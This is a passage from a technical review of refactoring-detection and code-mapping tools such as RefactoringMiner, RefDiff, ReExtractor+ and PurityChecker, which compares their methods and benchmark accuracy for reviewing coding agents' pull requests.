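| `Dir best = null;` | none |
| `long most = size;` | identical |
| `for (Dir dir : tier.dirs())` | identical |
| `if (dir.free() > most)` | identical after replacing the operator |
| `most = dir.free();` | identical |
| `best = dir;` | identical |
| `return best;` | none |

The first and last statements resemble statements in the old `choose`, but RefactoringMiner has already paired those old statements with statements in the new `choose`. Because five statements match and two don't, it reports that the agent extracted `roomiest` from `choose`.

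The rule is lenient. Just under half of the statements in the new method can have no match in the old code, so an extracted method with nine statements could include four that the agent had just written. Matched statements can also differ, as the `if` does here. The rule doesn't count unmatched statements in the old method, so it wouldn't count a permission check that the agent dropped while extracting the code.

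This leniency makes sense for a detector, because programmers often edit code as they extract it, and a stricter rule would miss those cases. But it means the label "Extract Method" describes only where most of the code came from. A separate component, PurityChecker, is meant to check whether a detected refactoring is pure.

### From refactorings to a diff of the whole commit

To draw a diff, RefactoringMiner needs to pair individual syntax-tree nodes as well as statements. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis start with the paired classes, methods and fields and the paired statements inside them. For each pair of statements, they run GumTree Simple on only those two statements' trees to match the names, operators and other parts. GumTree works better on such small trees because it has far fewer wrong matches to choose from, and none of them are in other methods. RefactoringMiner also stops it from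 pairing names whose parent nodes have different types, and corrects some of its pairings of method calls and operators.

The next stage adds pairs from detected refactorings. For an Extract Method, it pairs the statements that moved into the new method with their old versions and links each argument in the call to the code it replaced. In the Buck commit, the programmer passed `workingDir.get()` to the new method, and RefactoringMiner linked this argument to the same expression in the old code. For a Move Method, the stage pairs code across files. With these pairs, one old statement can also correspond to several new ones, or the reverse.

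If a pair from a refactoring conflicts with an earlier pair, RefactoringMiner keeps the one from the refactoring. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis argue that the mechanics of the refactoring guarantee that this pair is correct, but that is true only if the refactoring really took place. If RefactoringMiner wrongly identifies one method as coming from another, the mistaken pairs can replace correct ones, and the diff will show code as moved when it wasn't.

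The result covers a whole commit or pull request. A method that moved to another file has a purple border, and hovering over it shows where it came from or went. In the storage example, the reviewer would see that the method `choose` was edited, that five statements of the old search moved into `roomiest`, and that the operator changed inside one of those statements.

RefactoringMiner's list of refactorings is much less informative than its diff. For `roomiest`, the list would contain "Extract Method" whether or not the agent had changed `>=`. The tool's documentation gives 106 kinds of change that can appear in the list, from Move Class to Rename Variable, and none is a change of comparison operator. So an automated check that reads only this list can't catch the bug, even though the tool has recorded the operator change.

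This approach takes a lot of work to develop. *The story of RefactoringMiner. Slow research, long-term impact* (Tsantalis, 2026) describes more than ten years of research on the tool, which at first supported only Java and now supports several languages.

### RefDiff and bags of tokens

RefDiff also detects refactorings, but it doesn't pair statements at all. Silva and Valente (2017), in *RefDiff*, represent each method as a bag of tokens, the words and symbols that make up its code. The bag records how often each token occurs but not the order. RefDiff then measures how much two bags overlap:

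sim(e₁, e₂) = Σ min(w(e₁, t), w(e₂, t)) ÷ Σ max(w(e₁, t), w(e₂, t))

The sums run over all tokens t, and w(e, t) is the weight of token t in method e. The weight is the number of times the token occurs there, multiplied by log(1 + N ÷ n), where N is the number of code units (such as methods) under comparison and n is the number that contain the token. Rare tokens therefore count for more, because an unusual name is better evidence of where a method came from than `return`, which is in nearly every method.

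An extracted method is usually much smaller than the method it came from, so this formula would give a low score even to a perfect extraction. For that case RefDiff divides by the total weight of the extracted method alone, so the score is the share of its tokens that the old method also contains. RefDiff applies a different threshold to each kind of refactoring, which Silva and Valente chose by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 on ten commits. A moved class needs a score above 0.9, a renamed method 0.3 and an extracted method only 0.1. Because that last threshold is so low, RefDiff relies mostly on its conditions about calls to identify extracted methods, and these are much the same as RefactoringMiner's.

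The body of `roomiest` contains 50 tokens, and 49 of them also occur in the old `choose`, which gives a score of 0.98 if the weights are ignored. The unmatched token is `>`, but RefDiff reports only that the agent extracted a method and doesn't identify the unmatched token. If a programmer moved a Java version of `secure_foo` and put its authorisation check after the call, the score would be 1, because reordering doesn't change the bag of tokens.

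Ignoring the order of tokens helps RefDiff when statements no longer correspond one to one. Dig and colleagues, who compare RefDiff with their own tool, show a case in which a programmer replaced two separate `if` tests with a call to a new method that combines them in one condition. Most of the tokens are still there, so RefDiff can recognise the extraction. It does worse when the programmer changes the tokens themselves, for example by giving the new method's parameters different names from the variables they replace. RefactoringMiner handles such renaming by substituting arguments.

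### ReExtractor+ and the code that calls a method

Small methods that return a field or check for a missing value are often nearly identical, even when one is not a later version of the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues address this in *An Automated Approach to Discovering Software Refactorings by Comparing Successive Versions* with the tool ReExtractor+, which also considers where the rest of the program uses each method.

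ReExtractor+ first pairs classes, methods and fields that have kept their full names. For the others, it calculates two dice scores. The first, like GumTree's, measures how much of the code matches. The second measures how much the references match, meaning the other parts of the program that use the old or new version. The average of the two must be at least 0.5. Pairing one method can change the score of another, because the first may call the second, so ReExtractor+ repeats the scoring and pairing until nothing changes.

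With this formula, a method scores exactly 0.5 and still qualifies if it has identical code but entirely different callers, or the same callers but no code in common. Matching on callers alone can help to track a function that an agent has renamed and rewritten from scratch, since the rest of the program still uses it in the same places. But the reviewer could then learn very little from the label "renamed" about how much of the original code remains.

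ReExtractor+ compares statements in a similar way. It first looks for identical text and then allows for renamed items, substituted arguments and new variables. For the remaining statements, it averages the similarity of the two statements with the similarity of the other statements in their blocks. For an `if` or a loop, the similarity of the two statements depends only on how many of the statements inside them match, not on the condition. In the storage example, both assignments inside the `if` match, so this score is 1, and it would still be 1 if the agent had replaced `>=` with `<`. Ignoring the condition helps to find the right pair, but a high score is therefore no evidence that the condition is unchanged.

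For Extract Method, Liu and colleagues reuse RefactoringMiner's rule, including the requirement that matched statements outnumber the unmatched ones in the new method.

### sem and whole functions

The command-line tool sem works at a coarser level. It compares named units such as functions and classes, which its documentation calls entities, and can output the result as structured data for coding agents. According to its maker, Ataraxy Labs, sem matches entities in three phases. It first pairs those with the same identifier, which consists of the file's path, the kind of entity and its name. It then compares structural hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the syntax tree, to find entities with the same structure but a different name or location. Finally, it treats entities that share more than 80% of their tokens as probable renames.

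sem's method takes much less language-specific work than RefactoringMiner's rules, and sem covers 21 programming languages as well as formats such as JSON and Markdown. Ataraxy Labs measured 8 milliseconds for sem to compare a commit with five changed files, about the same as Git's own diff.

sem suits functions that move as a whole. If an agent moved the old `choose` to another file and changed only the operator, the two versions would still share nearly all their tokens, so sem could pair them even if the hash had changed. Extraction is harder, because the new function corresponds to only part of an old one. In the storage example, the first phase pairs `choose` with `choose` and marks it as modified. No old function is then left for `roomiest` to match, so sem reports it as added. The verbose mode prints the content of both functions, but nothing connects the loop in `roomiest` with the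 loop that used to be in `choose`, and the reviewer has to find the changed operator by reading the two.

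## How accurate are the tools on real repositories?

RefactoringMiner pairs old and new code almost perfectly on the benchmark its developers built. Another team checked newer commits with different judges and found many more mistakes. Much of the difference seems to come from which commits each team chose and how it decided what was correct.

### Mappings on bug fixes and refactorings

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis worked out the correct mapping for 800 bug fixes from 17 Java projects and 188 refactoring commits from 105 projects, then compared six tools' mappings with it. They left out unchanged classes, methods and fields because every tool matches identical code correctly, which would have inflated the scores.

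In *CSER 2024 Keynote*, Tsantalis (2024) added iASTMapper, a 2023 diff tool, to the comparison. For the tools with comparable output, the table gives the results at the finest level of detail, down to the names and operators inside statements. GumTree's greedy version, the default in GumTree 3.0, matches as many nodes as it can.

| Tool | Bug fixes: precision | Bug fixes: recall | Refactoring: precision | Refactoring: recall |
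|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| iASTMapper | 98.5% | 99.0% | 91.8% | 79.2% |
| GumTree Simple | 98.4% | 97.8% | 86.7% | 72.4% |
| GumTree greedy | 97.5% | 93.1% | 84.1% | 70.2% |

The gap on bug fixes is small, although GumTree's greedy version misses about 7% of the pairs. When Alikhanifard and Tsantalis counted only whole statements, all six tools scored above 98% on bug fixes. On the refactoring commits, RefactoringMiner's statement scores barely changed, but the other five tools' recall fell to between 71% and 76%.

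Bug fixes are easy to map because they leave most of a method intact, so a tool has few chances to pick the wrong match. On average, they altered about 1% of the lines in the files they touched, compared with about 9% for the refactoring commits, and the changes were usually within one method.

GumTree has particular trouble with renamed variables. In the 77 cases of renaming, the greedy version had 38.9% precision and 21.4% recall on the statements that used the variable. It did better on the 178 cases of Extract Method, with 74.9% precision and 63.8% recall. RefactoringMiner scored at least 98% on both measures for both refactorings. It also found 98.4% of the pairs in which one piece of code corresponds to several, as when duplicates are merged. None of the other tools found more than about 10% of these pairs, because they can match only one copy.

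RefactoringMiner also did well on code that moved between files, with 100% precision and 99.6% recall. GumTree reached about 90% precision and 97% recall after Alikhanifard and Tsantalis added Staged Tree Matching so that it could follow such moves. The refactoring commits they chose for the benchmark each changed only one or two files, because building the reference mappings was so laborious. The benchmark therefore has no refactoring commits that resemble a pull request moving code among dozens of files, which is where a reviewer most needs help.

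Averages over thousands of pairs also don't show how often a reviewer would see a mistake. RefactoringMiner got every pair right in 70.2% of the refactoring commits, so about three in ten contained at least one wrong or missing pair. GumTree Simple got every pair right in 8.5% of these commits, and the greedy version did so in 4.8%. Many of the mistakes are probably harmless, such as a closing `return` matched with the wrong one of two identical copies.

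### Who decided which pairs were correct

To build the reference mappings, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis ran the six tools on each commit and inspected the results. If a tool's mapping looked entirely right, they adopted it. Otherwise they combined the correct parts of several tools' mappings and added any pairs that no tool had matched correctly. Alikhanifard inspected most commits alone. The two discussed the 33 commits that contained doubtful pairs. When they couldn't agree, they asked colleagues in their research group to vote. The work took six person-months.

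Starting from the tools' output saves a lot of typing, but it favours the tools. Several mappings of the same change may be defensible, and a judge who sees a plausible one has little reason to look for another. RefactoringMiner probably benefited most, because its mappings of the refactoring commits were good enough to adopt far more often than the other tools' were. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis acknowledge that they can't call the reference set completely unbiased, since everyone who validated it belonged to their group.

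RefactoringMiner's developers also knew these commits well. The refactoring commits come from a dataset that they kept extending from 2018 to 2023 while they improved the tool. The share of commits with every statement paired correctly rose from 53.5% in version 2.0 to 88.1% in version 3.0. Some of that gain may come from fixing problems in these particular commits, which wouldn't help as much on other commits.

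Evidence of GumTree's weakness also comes from outside this benchmark. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis cite earlier work by Fan and colleagues, who compared several tools' mappings automatically and concluded that GumTree's were inaccurate for 20% to 29% of file revisions. There is less outside evidence to support RefactoringMiner's near-perfect scores.

Liu and colleagues, who developed ReExtractor+, asked three experienced developers to check mappings from the three most recent selected commits in each of 20 Java projects. For statements, RefactoringMiner had 94.2% precision and 79.3% recall, compared with 96.9% and 94.2% for ReExtractor+. RefactoringMiner's recall was much higher for methods, at 96.6%.

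A recall of 79% is far below the 99.5% that Alikhanifard and Tsantalis report for statements in refactoring commits. One reason is that RefactoringMiner pairs two statements only if it can make their text identical. In a commit to Checkstyle, a programmer replaced the variable `lmessage`, of type `Violation`, with `message`, of type `LocalizedMessage`, and rewrote much of the declaration. The judges considered the new declaration a later version of the old one, but RefactoringMiner did not pair them. When a statement has changed this much, a reviewer might reasonably pair the two versions or leave them unpaired.

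Liu and colleagues were also testing their own tool, ReExtractor+, so any bias in their study could favour it. Their result is still a good reason not to expect RefactoringMiner to reach 99% on an unfamiliar repository.

### Detecting refactorings by name

A detector's report is correct if it names the right operation on the right code. To measure this, Liu and colleagues ran RefactoringMiner 3.0.10 and ReExtractor+ on the same 20 projects. They started from the latest commit in each project and worked backwards, keeping only commits on which the two tools disagreed, until they had 20 commits per project. Three refactoring experts then independently judged every reported refactoring. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

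On these 400 commits, ReExtractor+ had 94.5% precision and 88.3% recall, compared with 86.2% and 74.6% for RefactoringMiner. ReExtractor+ found 3,014 real refactorings and made 174 false reports, while RefactoringMiner found 2,545 and made 408.

| Refactoring | RefactoringMiner: precision | RefactoringMiner: recall | ReExtractor+: precision | ReExtractor+: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract Method | 92.8% | 70.9% | 98.1% | 79.8% |
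| Extract and Move Method | 70.7% | 44.5% | 93.8% | 89.1% |
| Move Method | 94.7% | 90.8% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| Inline Method | 78.1% | 67.6% | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Rename Method | 86.4% | 89.4% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Move Class | 65.4% | 73.2% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Rename Class | 83.1% | 66.4% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Rename Variable | 84.9% | 77.4% | 89.0% | 84.9% |

(Inline Method is the reverse of Extract Method: it replaces a call with the code of the method.)

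RefactoringMiner reported fewer than half of the cases in which a programmer had extracted code into a new method in another class. A reviewer would see the missed cases as unrelated deletions and additions. In 19 of the 400 commits, RefactoringMiner also confused similar classes that had been moved or renamed together. One such mistake can cause several others, because the methods in an unmatched class may look as if they had moved somewhere else.

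The percentages don't describe ordinary commits, because Liu and colleagues discarded every commit on which the tools agreed. They argued that identical results make no difference to the comparison, which is true of the gap in the number of mistakes but not of the percentages. If both tools were right about most of the discarded commits, including them would have raised both tools' scores and narrowed the gap between them. Including any false reports that the tools shared would also have made the 57.4% smaller.

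The recall figures have the opposite problem, because Liu and colleagues counted a refactoring as missed only if the other tool had found it. Refactorings that both tools overlooked don't count against either, so recall among all the refactorings in those commits can't be higher than they report and could be a good deal lower.

On RefactoringMiner's own benchmark, where most commits date from 2015, the two tools nearly tied. RefactoringMiner had 96.6% precision and 84.2% recall, and ReExtractor+ had 95.3% and 83.8%. This older benchmark contains only one commit with the kind of class confusion that Liu and colleagues found in 19 of theirs. So which tool does better, and by how much, depends heavily on how many renamed and moved classes a dataset contains.

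### How a tool's output gets into the answers

Liu and colleagues found an example of this in the older benchmark. A programmer had renamed the method `getLocations` to `getDirectories`, but RefactoringMiner reported the new name as `getClassNames`, and the people who validated the benchmark accepted this as correct. Any later tool that reported the right name would have lost a point.

RefDiff's best-known scores also come from this benchmark. Silva (2020), in *Mining Refactorings from Version Histories*, reports 96% precision and 80% recall for RefDiff 2.0 on Java. The reference set started with refactorings that RefactoringMiner and the first version of RefDiff had found, which people then checked. Silva kept the 11 kinds that both tools support, leaving 3,031 confirmed refactorings from a collection of 538 commits.

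RefDiff 2.0 then reported 263 refactorings that weren't in the reference set, and two researchers judged each of them. They initially gave the same verdict on 175. After discussing the other 88, they accepted 79 and rejected nine. In total, they added 217 to the reference set, bringing it to 3,248.

Extending the set was fair, because otherwise a new tool would be penalized for finding refactorings that earlier tools had missed. But a good part of the result depended on those discussions. If the researchers had rejected the 79 disputed cases, RefDiff's precision would have been about 93%, which is still good, but the drop from the reported figure is about as large as many of the gaps between competing tools.

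### Refactorings applied by an editor

Creating the refactorings automatically avoids the need for human judges. In *A Technique to Test Refactoring Detection Tools*, Leandro, Gheyi and colleagues used Eclipse to apply one refactoring at a time to four open-source Java projects. They then ran the detectors on the code before and after, and compared the results with the refactoring Eclipse had applied. They report a total of 9,885 refactorings, but their counts by type add up to 9,858, which matches their percentages.

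The table shows how often each detector's report included the refactoring that Eclipse had applied, whether or not the detector also reported others.

| Refactoring | Applied by Eclipse | RefactoringMiner 2.0.3 | RefDiff 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename Method | 2,740 | 98.6% | 86.9% |
| Extract Method | 2,470 | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| Move Method | 1,558 | 89.2% | 91.9% |
| Extract Interface | 1,376 | 99.8% | 100% |
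| Inline Method | 901 | 73.1% | 94.2% |
| Rename Class | 643 | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Push Down Method (to subclasses) | 145 | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Pull Up Method (to a parent class) | 25 | 92.0% | 100% |
| All | 9,858 | 94.7% | 92.6% |

RefactoringMiner missed more than a quarter of the inlined methods, and RefDiff missed about one in eight renamed methods. These should have been easy cases, since nobody had edited anything else at the same time. Very short methods caused some of the misses. For example, RefactoringMiner reported nothing when Eclipse renamed the one-line method `setAttribute` to `setAttr`.

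Leandro and colleagues reported 34 issues to the tools' developers. RefactoringMiner's developers fixed 15 of the 20 issues sent to them and rejected three, and the other two were duplicates. RefDiff's developers fixed one of 14. Another was a duplicate, and 12 remained open without an answer. The table's scores for RefactoringMiner are therefore out of date, although Inline Method was still among its weaker types when Liu and colleagues tested a much later version.

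Eclipse's refactorings are also not very realistic. To test Extract Method, for instance, the researchers had Eclipse extract the second statement of a method, and add further statements only if that failed. People and coding agents usually extract code that belongs together, and often change it at the same time. The test is most useful for finding bugs in detectors, but gives only a rough idea of how often a reviewer would run into them.

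### What counts as one refactoring

RefactoringMiner reported other refactorings along with the right one in about 20% of the cases, and RefDiff did so in 14%. Whether the extra reports are mistakes depends on how one counts. When Eclipse renamed a class called `Replacement`, RefactoringMiner reported the rename and 245 other refactorings, mostly changes to the types of variables, parameters and return values. Those types had all changed, because the code referred to the class by its new name, but the programmer would say they had just renamed a class.

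When Eclipse pushed one method down into 11 subclasses, both detectors reported 11 refactorings. Leandro and colleagues argue that this is a single operation in Martin Fowler's standard catalogue. They raised both questions with RefactoringMiner's developers, who prefer to list every instance and did not accept the reports.

A single class rename can add hundreds of correct reports to one tool's total and only one to another's, which affects the accuracy figures. It also affects the counts of agents' refactorings. Horikawa and colleagues used RefactoringMiner and found that changing a variable's type was the second most common kind of refactoring in commits with a stated aim. Some of those changes may be side effects of renaming a class. The share of commits with any refactoring is less sensitive to this, since each commit counts once no matter how many refactorings the tool reports in it.

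The length of the list is itself a problem, because a reviewer who has to read 246 entries to learn that a class was renamed may well stop before reaching an entry that matters.

### Which languages the figures cover

Almost all the published figures are for Java. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis described RefactoringMiner in 2024 as a tool for Java programs. By April 2026, its documentation listed three languages as supported for both detecting refactorings and drawing diffs, although the introduction, probably out of date, still described a tool for "the history of a Java project". The benchmark scores above apply only to Java. There is no reason to assume that RefactoringMiner is as accurate for the newly supported languages, because many of the rules that make it accurate depend on the language.

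RefDiff is unusual among these tools because Silva measured its precision and recall for Java, JavaScript and C. Adding a language takes relatively little work because RefDiff compares code using tokens instead of language-specific rules. The packages for the three existing languages contain between 615 and 1,137 lines of code each.

ReExtractor+ works only on Java. Liu and colleagues expect it would be difficult to adapt to Python or JavaScript because it relies on knowing each variable's type, which programmers don't have to declare in those languages.

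Python has several detectors. *ActRef* (2025) describes two that borrow from RefactoringMiner. One translates Python into Java's syntax tree, which can lose features that Java doesn't have, and then applies the original rules. The other, PyRef, applies similar rules to Python's own syntax tree, and its developers checked it against a reference set they built by hand. *Support Python in RefDetect* extends another detector to Python and evaluates it on test cases. These can show that the rules work as intended, but not how often they fail on ordinary commits.

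GumTree and sem cover many more languages, but that isn't evidence of accuracy. GumTree's benchmark scores come from Java code, and the speed Ataraxy Labs reports for sem doesn't show whether its pairings are right.

### Whether the results apply to agents' code

None of these evaluations set out to test code written by coding agents. The bug fixes that Alikhanifard and Tsantalis used come from a collection released between 2015 and 2020, and most of the older refactoring commits date from 2015. Liu and colleagues collected the newest commits on 28 March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. A few of those commits may contain AI-suggested code, but the researchers didn't label or analyse them separately.

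Agents' code could be harder to map partly because it often includes tests. Watanabe and colleagues found that agents often add or change tests alongside other work, and Alikhanifard and Tsantalis found that RefactoringMiner is less accurate on tests because they contain many similar statements, each with several plausible matches. RefactoringMiner would also make more mistakes on larger pull requests. In the largest quarter of the patches that Liu and colleagues examined, it averaged 2.4 false reports and 4.3 missed refactorings per commit.

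On the other hand, an agent that moves code without rewriting it would make the task easier. Nobody can tell from the existing figures whether agents make it easier or harder overall. A random sample of recent agent pull requests, with reference mappings made by people who hadn't seen any tool's output, would be much more informative than another test on the 2015 commits.

### What a correct mapping leaves open

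If RefactoringMiner did reach 99% recall on agents' code, a reviewer could rely on it to find the old version of almost any line. That would make small edits, such as the changed operator in the storage example, much easier to notice. But mapping scores don't measure behaviour, so 99% recall doesn't mean that a reviewer will catch 99% of behaviour changes, or even that the tool will draw attention to them.

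RefactoringMiner's remaining mistakes are also spread unevenly. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis looked at 15 commits with some of its lowest scores and found that it still mismatched `return`, `break` and `continue` statements, especially where the programmer had heavily restructured the control flow. Those statements often determine whether a permission check has any effect, as the `return` in `secure_foo` does.

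The reference mappings also build in an assumption about behaviour. When a programmer had restructured a condition, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis preferred the mapping that showed the change as preserving behaviour. In one commit, the old code returned `null` under this condition:

```java
sf == null || sf.getParam() == null
```

The programmer replaced it with the opposite condition and swapped the two outcomes, so the program still did the same thing:

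```java
sf != null && sf.getParam() != null
```

The researchers took this as evidence that their pairing was right. That is sensible for finished code that probably works, but a reviewer of an agent's pull request can't assume the code works.

If an agent made the same change but forgot to replace `||` with `&&`, the program would crash whenever `sf` was null. The best mapping would be the same as before, and a perfect diff would highlight the two comparisons that changed from `==` to `!=`. It would show the `||` as unchanged, because the agent hadn't touched it, even though that is where the bug is.

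## Can a tool tell a pure refactoring from one that also changes behaviour?

A refactoring detector can name an operation correctly even when the edit changes what the program does. *RefFilter* (2025) describes examples from a tool that helps merge two programmers' work. The tool discards warnings about conflicting changes if the changes look like refactoring, and it sometimes discarded warnings it should have kept. In 17 of those cases, the refactoring was Change Attribute Type, which gives a field a new declared type. RefactoringMiner's reported precision for this refactoring is 100%, but correctly detecting a type change doesn't show whether the program's behaviour changed. For instance, changing a field from a `List` to a `Set` stops it from keeping duplicates.

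This distinction affects the residual change, which is the part of a diff left after a tool subtracts the refactorings it detects. The reviewer won't see a behaviour change if the tool subtracts it along with a refactoring, and has to read harmless edits if the tool subtracts too little.

One safeguard is to subtract only pure refactorings, which have no other edits mixed in. Purity doesn't guarantee that behaviour is preserved, though, because a method moved word for word may behave differently in its new place. An impure refactoring can also leave behaviour unchanged, as when an agent extracts a method and rewrites `dir.free() >= most` as `most <= dir.free()` in the process.

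### How PurityChecker judges an edit

Pedram Nouri developed PurityChecker, an extension of RefactoringMiner, in a 2023 thesis at Concordia University. As *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes it, PurityChecker examines the refactorings that RefactoringMiner has detected in a commit to find which of the original statements moved, changed or had parts replaced. It then compares those changes with predefined purity rules. In essence, an edit passes if the refactoring itself requires it, and any other edit makes the refactoring impure.

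RefactoringMiner's pairs and replacements provide most of what such a test needs. In the storage example, the coding agent extracted the search for the directory with the most free space from `choose` into the new method `roomiest`, and `>=` became `>` along the way. The edits compare with the requirements of Extract Method as follows:

| Edit | Does the extraction require it? |
|---|---|
| The starting value and the loop move into `roomiest` | Yes, this is the extracted code |
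| `roomiest` declares its own variable `best` | Yes, because the loop assigns a value to it |
| `roomiest` ends with `return best;` | Yes, because `choose` needs the result |
| `choose` calls `roomiest` and stores the result | Yes, the call replaces the extracted code |
| `>=` becomes `>` | No |

By this reasoning, PurityChecker should classify the extraction as impure because the operator changed. That would improve on RefactoringMiner's list of refactorings, which omits the operator change. But the classification wouldn't depend on what the new operator does, so PurityChecker would also classify the harmless `most <= dir.free()` as impure unless a rule makes an exception for it.

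The rules can't reject every replacement, because extraction often turns a fixed value into a parameter. In the `createAddress` example, substituting the argument `"127.0.0.1"` for the parameter `host` restored the old text, which shows that the replacement is part of the extraction. If the programmer had passed `"127.0.0.2"` by mistake, the substitution would have left a difference that isn't part of the extraction.

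### Two evaluations of PurityChecker

The best-known accuracy figures for PurityChecker come from Nouri's thesis. *MANTRA* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites them as an average precision of 95% and recall of 88% on the Refactoring Oracle Dataset, the benchmark that RefactoringMiner's developers built. This means that about five in every 100 refactorings the tool called pure were not, and it missed about 12 in every 100 pure refactorings.

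Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *SemaDiff*, got much worse results when they ran PurityChecker on 183 commits from seven Java projects. They were comparing it with their own tool, which runs generated tests on both versions of the code. Each commit contained at least one refactoring, and the researchers had labelled it by hand as preserving or changing behaviour.

| | Nouri | Ayub and colleagues |
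|---|---|---|
| Unit of judgment | A single refactoring | A whole commit |
| What the tool should identify | Pure refactorings | Commits that change behaviour |
| Precision | 95% | 66.67% |
| Recall | 88% | 76.19% |
| Commits without a result | no figure | 65.03% |
| Correct, as a share of all commits | no figure | 20.77% |

In whole numbers, PurityChecker returned no result for 119 commits and a verdict for 64, of which 38 were correct. That is an accuracy of 59.4% on the commits for which it gave a verdict. Ayub and colleagues report only percentages for this test, but just one set of counts fits their precision and recall:

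| Researchers' label | Tool: changes behaviour | Tool: preserves behaviour | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes behaviour (95 commits) | 32 | 10 | 53 |
| Preserves behaviour (88 commits) | 16 | 6 | 66 |

The precision is 32 out of 48, or 66.67%, and the recall is 32 out of 42, or 76.19%. (The text of the paper swaps the totals of 95 and 88, but its recall figures for the other tools work only with 95 behaviour-changing commits.)

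PurityChecker's warnings were right 66.7% of the time, which is hardly better than labelling every commit as behaviour-changing without reading any code. That would have been right 65.6% of the time, because 42 of the 64 commits changed behaviour. Ayub and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their description of PurityChecker as "achieving high accuracy within its scope", meaning on the commits for which it returned a result.

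The commits that a tool classifies as pure matter most to a reviewer deciding which refactorings to skim. PurityChecker classified 16 commits as pure, and ten of them changed behaviour according to the labels. The sample is small, but the error rate is far higher than the five in 100 that Nouri's precision implies.

### Why the results are so far apart

PurityChecker's results are missing for some commits because it supports only nine types of refactoring, all at the method level, compared with RefactoringMiner's 106. Ayub and colleagues report that PurityChecker returns nothing for commits with unsupported types, so a single renamed class may be enough to leave a commit without a result. Because of this limit, its accuracy on the 183 commits could not have exceeded 35%, even if all 64 of its results had been correct.

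The same limit affects anyone who uses PurityChecker to collect examples. For MANTRA, a system that refactors code with language models, Xu and colleagues started with the 12,526 refactorings in the Refactoring Oracle Dataset, most of them impure, and kept 905 pure ones. Because the 12,526 include many types that PurityChecker can't judge, the 905 don't show how common pure refactoring is.

Neither narrow coverage nor the choice of what to count as a positive explains the mistakes among the 64 verdicts, but that choice does make the published figures hard to compare. Nouri measured precision on refactorings that the tool called pure, while Ayub and colleagues measured it on commits that the tool flagged as changing behaviour. Recalculating Ayub and colleagues' results for behaviour-preserving commits gives a precision of 6 out of 16 (37.5%) and a recall of 6 out of 22 (27.3%). These are the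 figures to compare with Nouri's 95% and 88%, and they are even less favourable than the published figures suggest.

More of the gap probably comes from judging whole commits. Suppose a commit contains eight refactorings, roughly the average that Horikawa and colleagues found in agents' commits with a stated refactoring aim. If PurityChecker calls all eight pure, and each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. This assumes the errors are independent, but they may cluster in a few difficult commits. A commit can also change behaviour in code that none of its refactorings touch, so PurityChecker can be right about every refactoring and still be wrong about the commit.

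Ayub and colleagues also defined behaviour change very broadly, counting any added functionality. Even making a private method public counted, because other programs could then call it. Some of the ten commits that PurityChecker wrongly cleared may contain such additions alongside pure refactorings. A reviewer would still want to see the additions, but wouldn't be misled by being told that the refactorings were pure. Some of the 16 false alarms may come from extra edits that made a refactoring impure without changing behaviour. The published totals don't show how many of the 26 errors had these causes.

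Nouri's figures may be optimistic too, because they come from RefactoringMiner's own benchmark, whose commits are mostly older, whereas Ayub and colleagues used commits from 2020 to 2026. They had an interest in showing that their own tool was better. But Nikolaos Tsantalis, who leads the work on RefactoringMiner, co-wrote their paper, so hostility to PurityChecker probably doesn't explain its low scores.

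Two manual checks of other collections gave different results. SWE-Refactor is a benchmark of 1,099 refactorings that PurityChecker had classified as pure. Xu and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 and found that all were pure. If PurityChecker's precision were 95%, about ten should have been impure. But the refactorings also had to compile, pass the project's tests and involve code that the tests run, and these filters may have removed some of PurityChecker's mistakes. Xu and colleagues also judged single refactorings of six types, which is easier than judging whole commits.

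For *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026), two people inspected 543 refactoring commits that had already passed automated checks. They removed 62 (11.4%) that contained more than refactoring. The study required both versions to compile and the tests to stay the same and exercise the modified code. Commits that meet those conditions can evidently still include other edits. The inspectors initially disagreed on only 23 commits, so people seem able to judge fairly consistently whether a commit is a pure refactoring when they read the whole diff.

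The evidence supports using PurityChecker to filter a large collection of refactorings, where a researcher can tolerate some errors and discard everything the tool can't classify. It doesn't support skipping review of a commit because the tool labelled its refactorings as pure.

### Edits that should be there but aren't

A test of whether each edit is necessary can overlook a necessary edit that the programmer forgot. Suppose the agent had extracted `roomiest` perfectly, with the original `>=`, but had written this in `choose`:

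```java
if (tier.isOnline()) {
    roomiest(tier, size);
}
```

The call is missing `best =`, so `best` stays `null` and `choose` never finds a directory. The code still compiles because Java lets a program ignore a method's return value. Every statement in the loop matches its old version exactly, so a check that looked only for changes inside the extracted code would miss the mistake.

RefDistiller looks for missing and extra edits in manual refactorings. In the storage example, the changed operator would be an extra edit, and the lost assignment would be a missing one. To find a missing edit, a tool needs a description of everything the refactoring should have changed, including code outside the method that moved. It can then compare those expected edits with the programmer's actual edits.

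Such a tool is needed because programmers make most refactorings by hand, about 90% according to an estimate cited by Alves (2015). Alves explains that this is error-prone because they have to coordinate related edits across files, variables and methods. An editor's refactoring command makes those edits together, but a coding agent that rewrites the text of the files itself has to coordinate them as a person would, so it could also miss one.

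RefDistiller's approach still depends on identifying the refactoring correctly. If a detector mistakes an extracted method for a renamed one, the list of expected edits will be wrong, and the tool may report unnecessary edits as missing.

### How much harmless change remains

A tool that never subtracted a behaviour change by mistake would still save little time if it left most harmless edits in the residual. Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*, measured this with 100 pairs of Java methods. The methods in each pair have different code but return the same output for any given input, so any difference a tool leaves unexplained is unnecessary reading for a reviewer checking whether the output changed.

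The researchers treated one method as the old version, L, and the other as the new version, R. They applied the detected refactorings to L, which gave an intermediate version, M, and calculated how much of the original difference had gone:

share explained = 1 − Δ(M, R) ÷ Δ(L, R)

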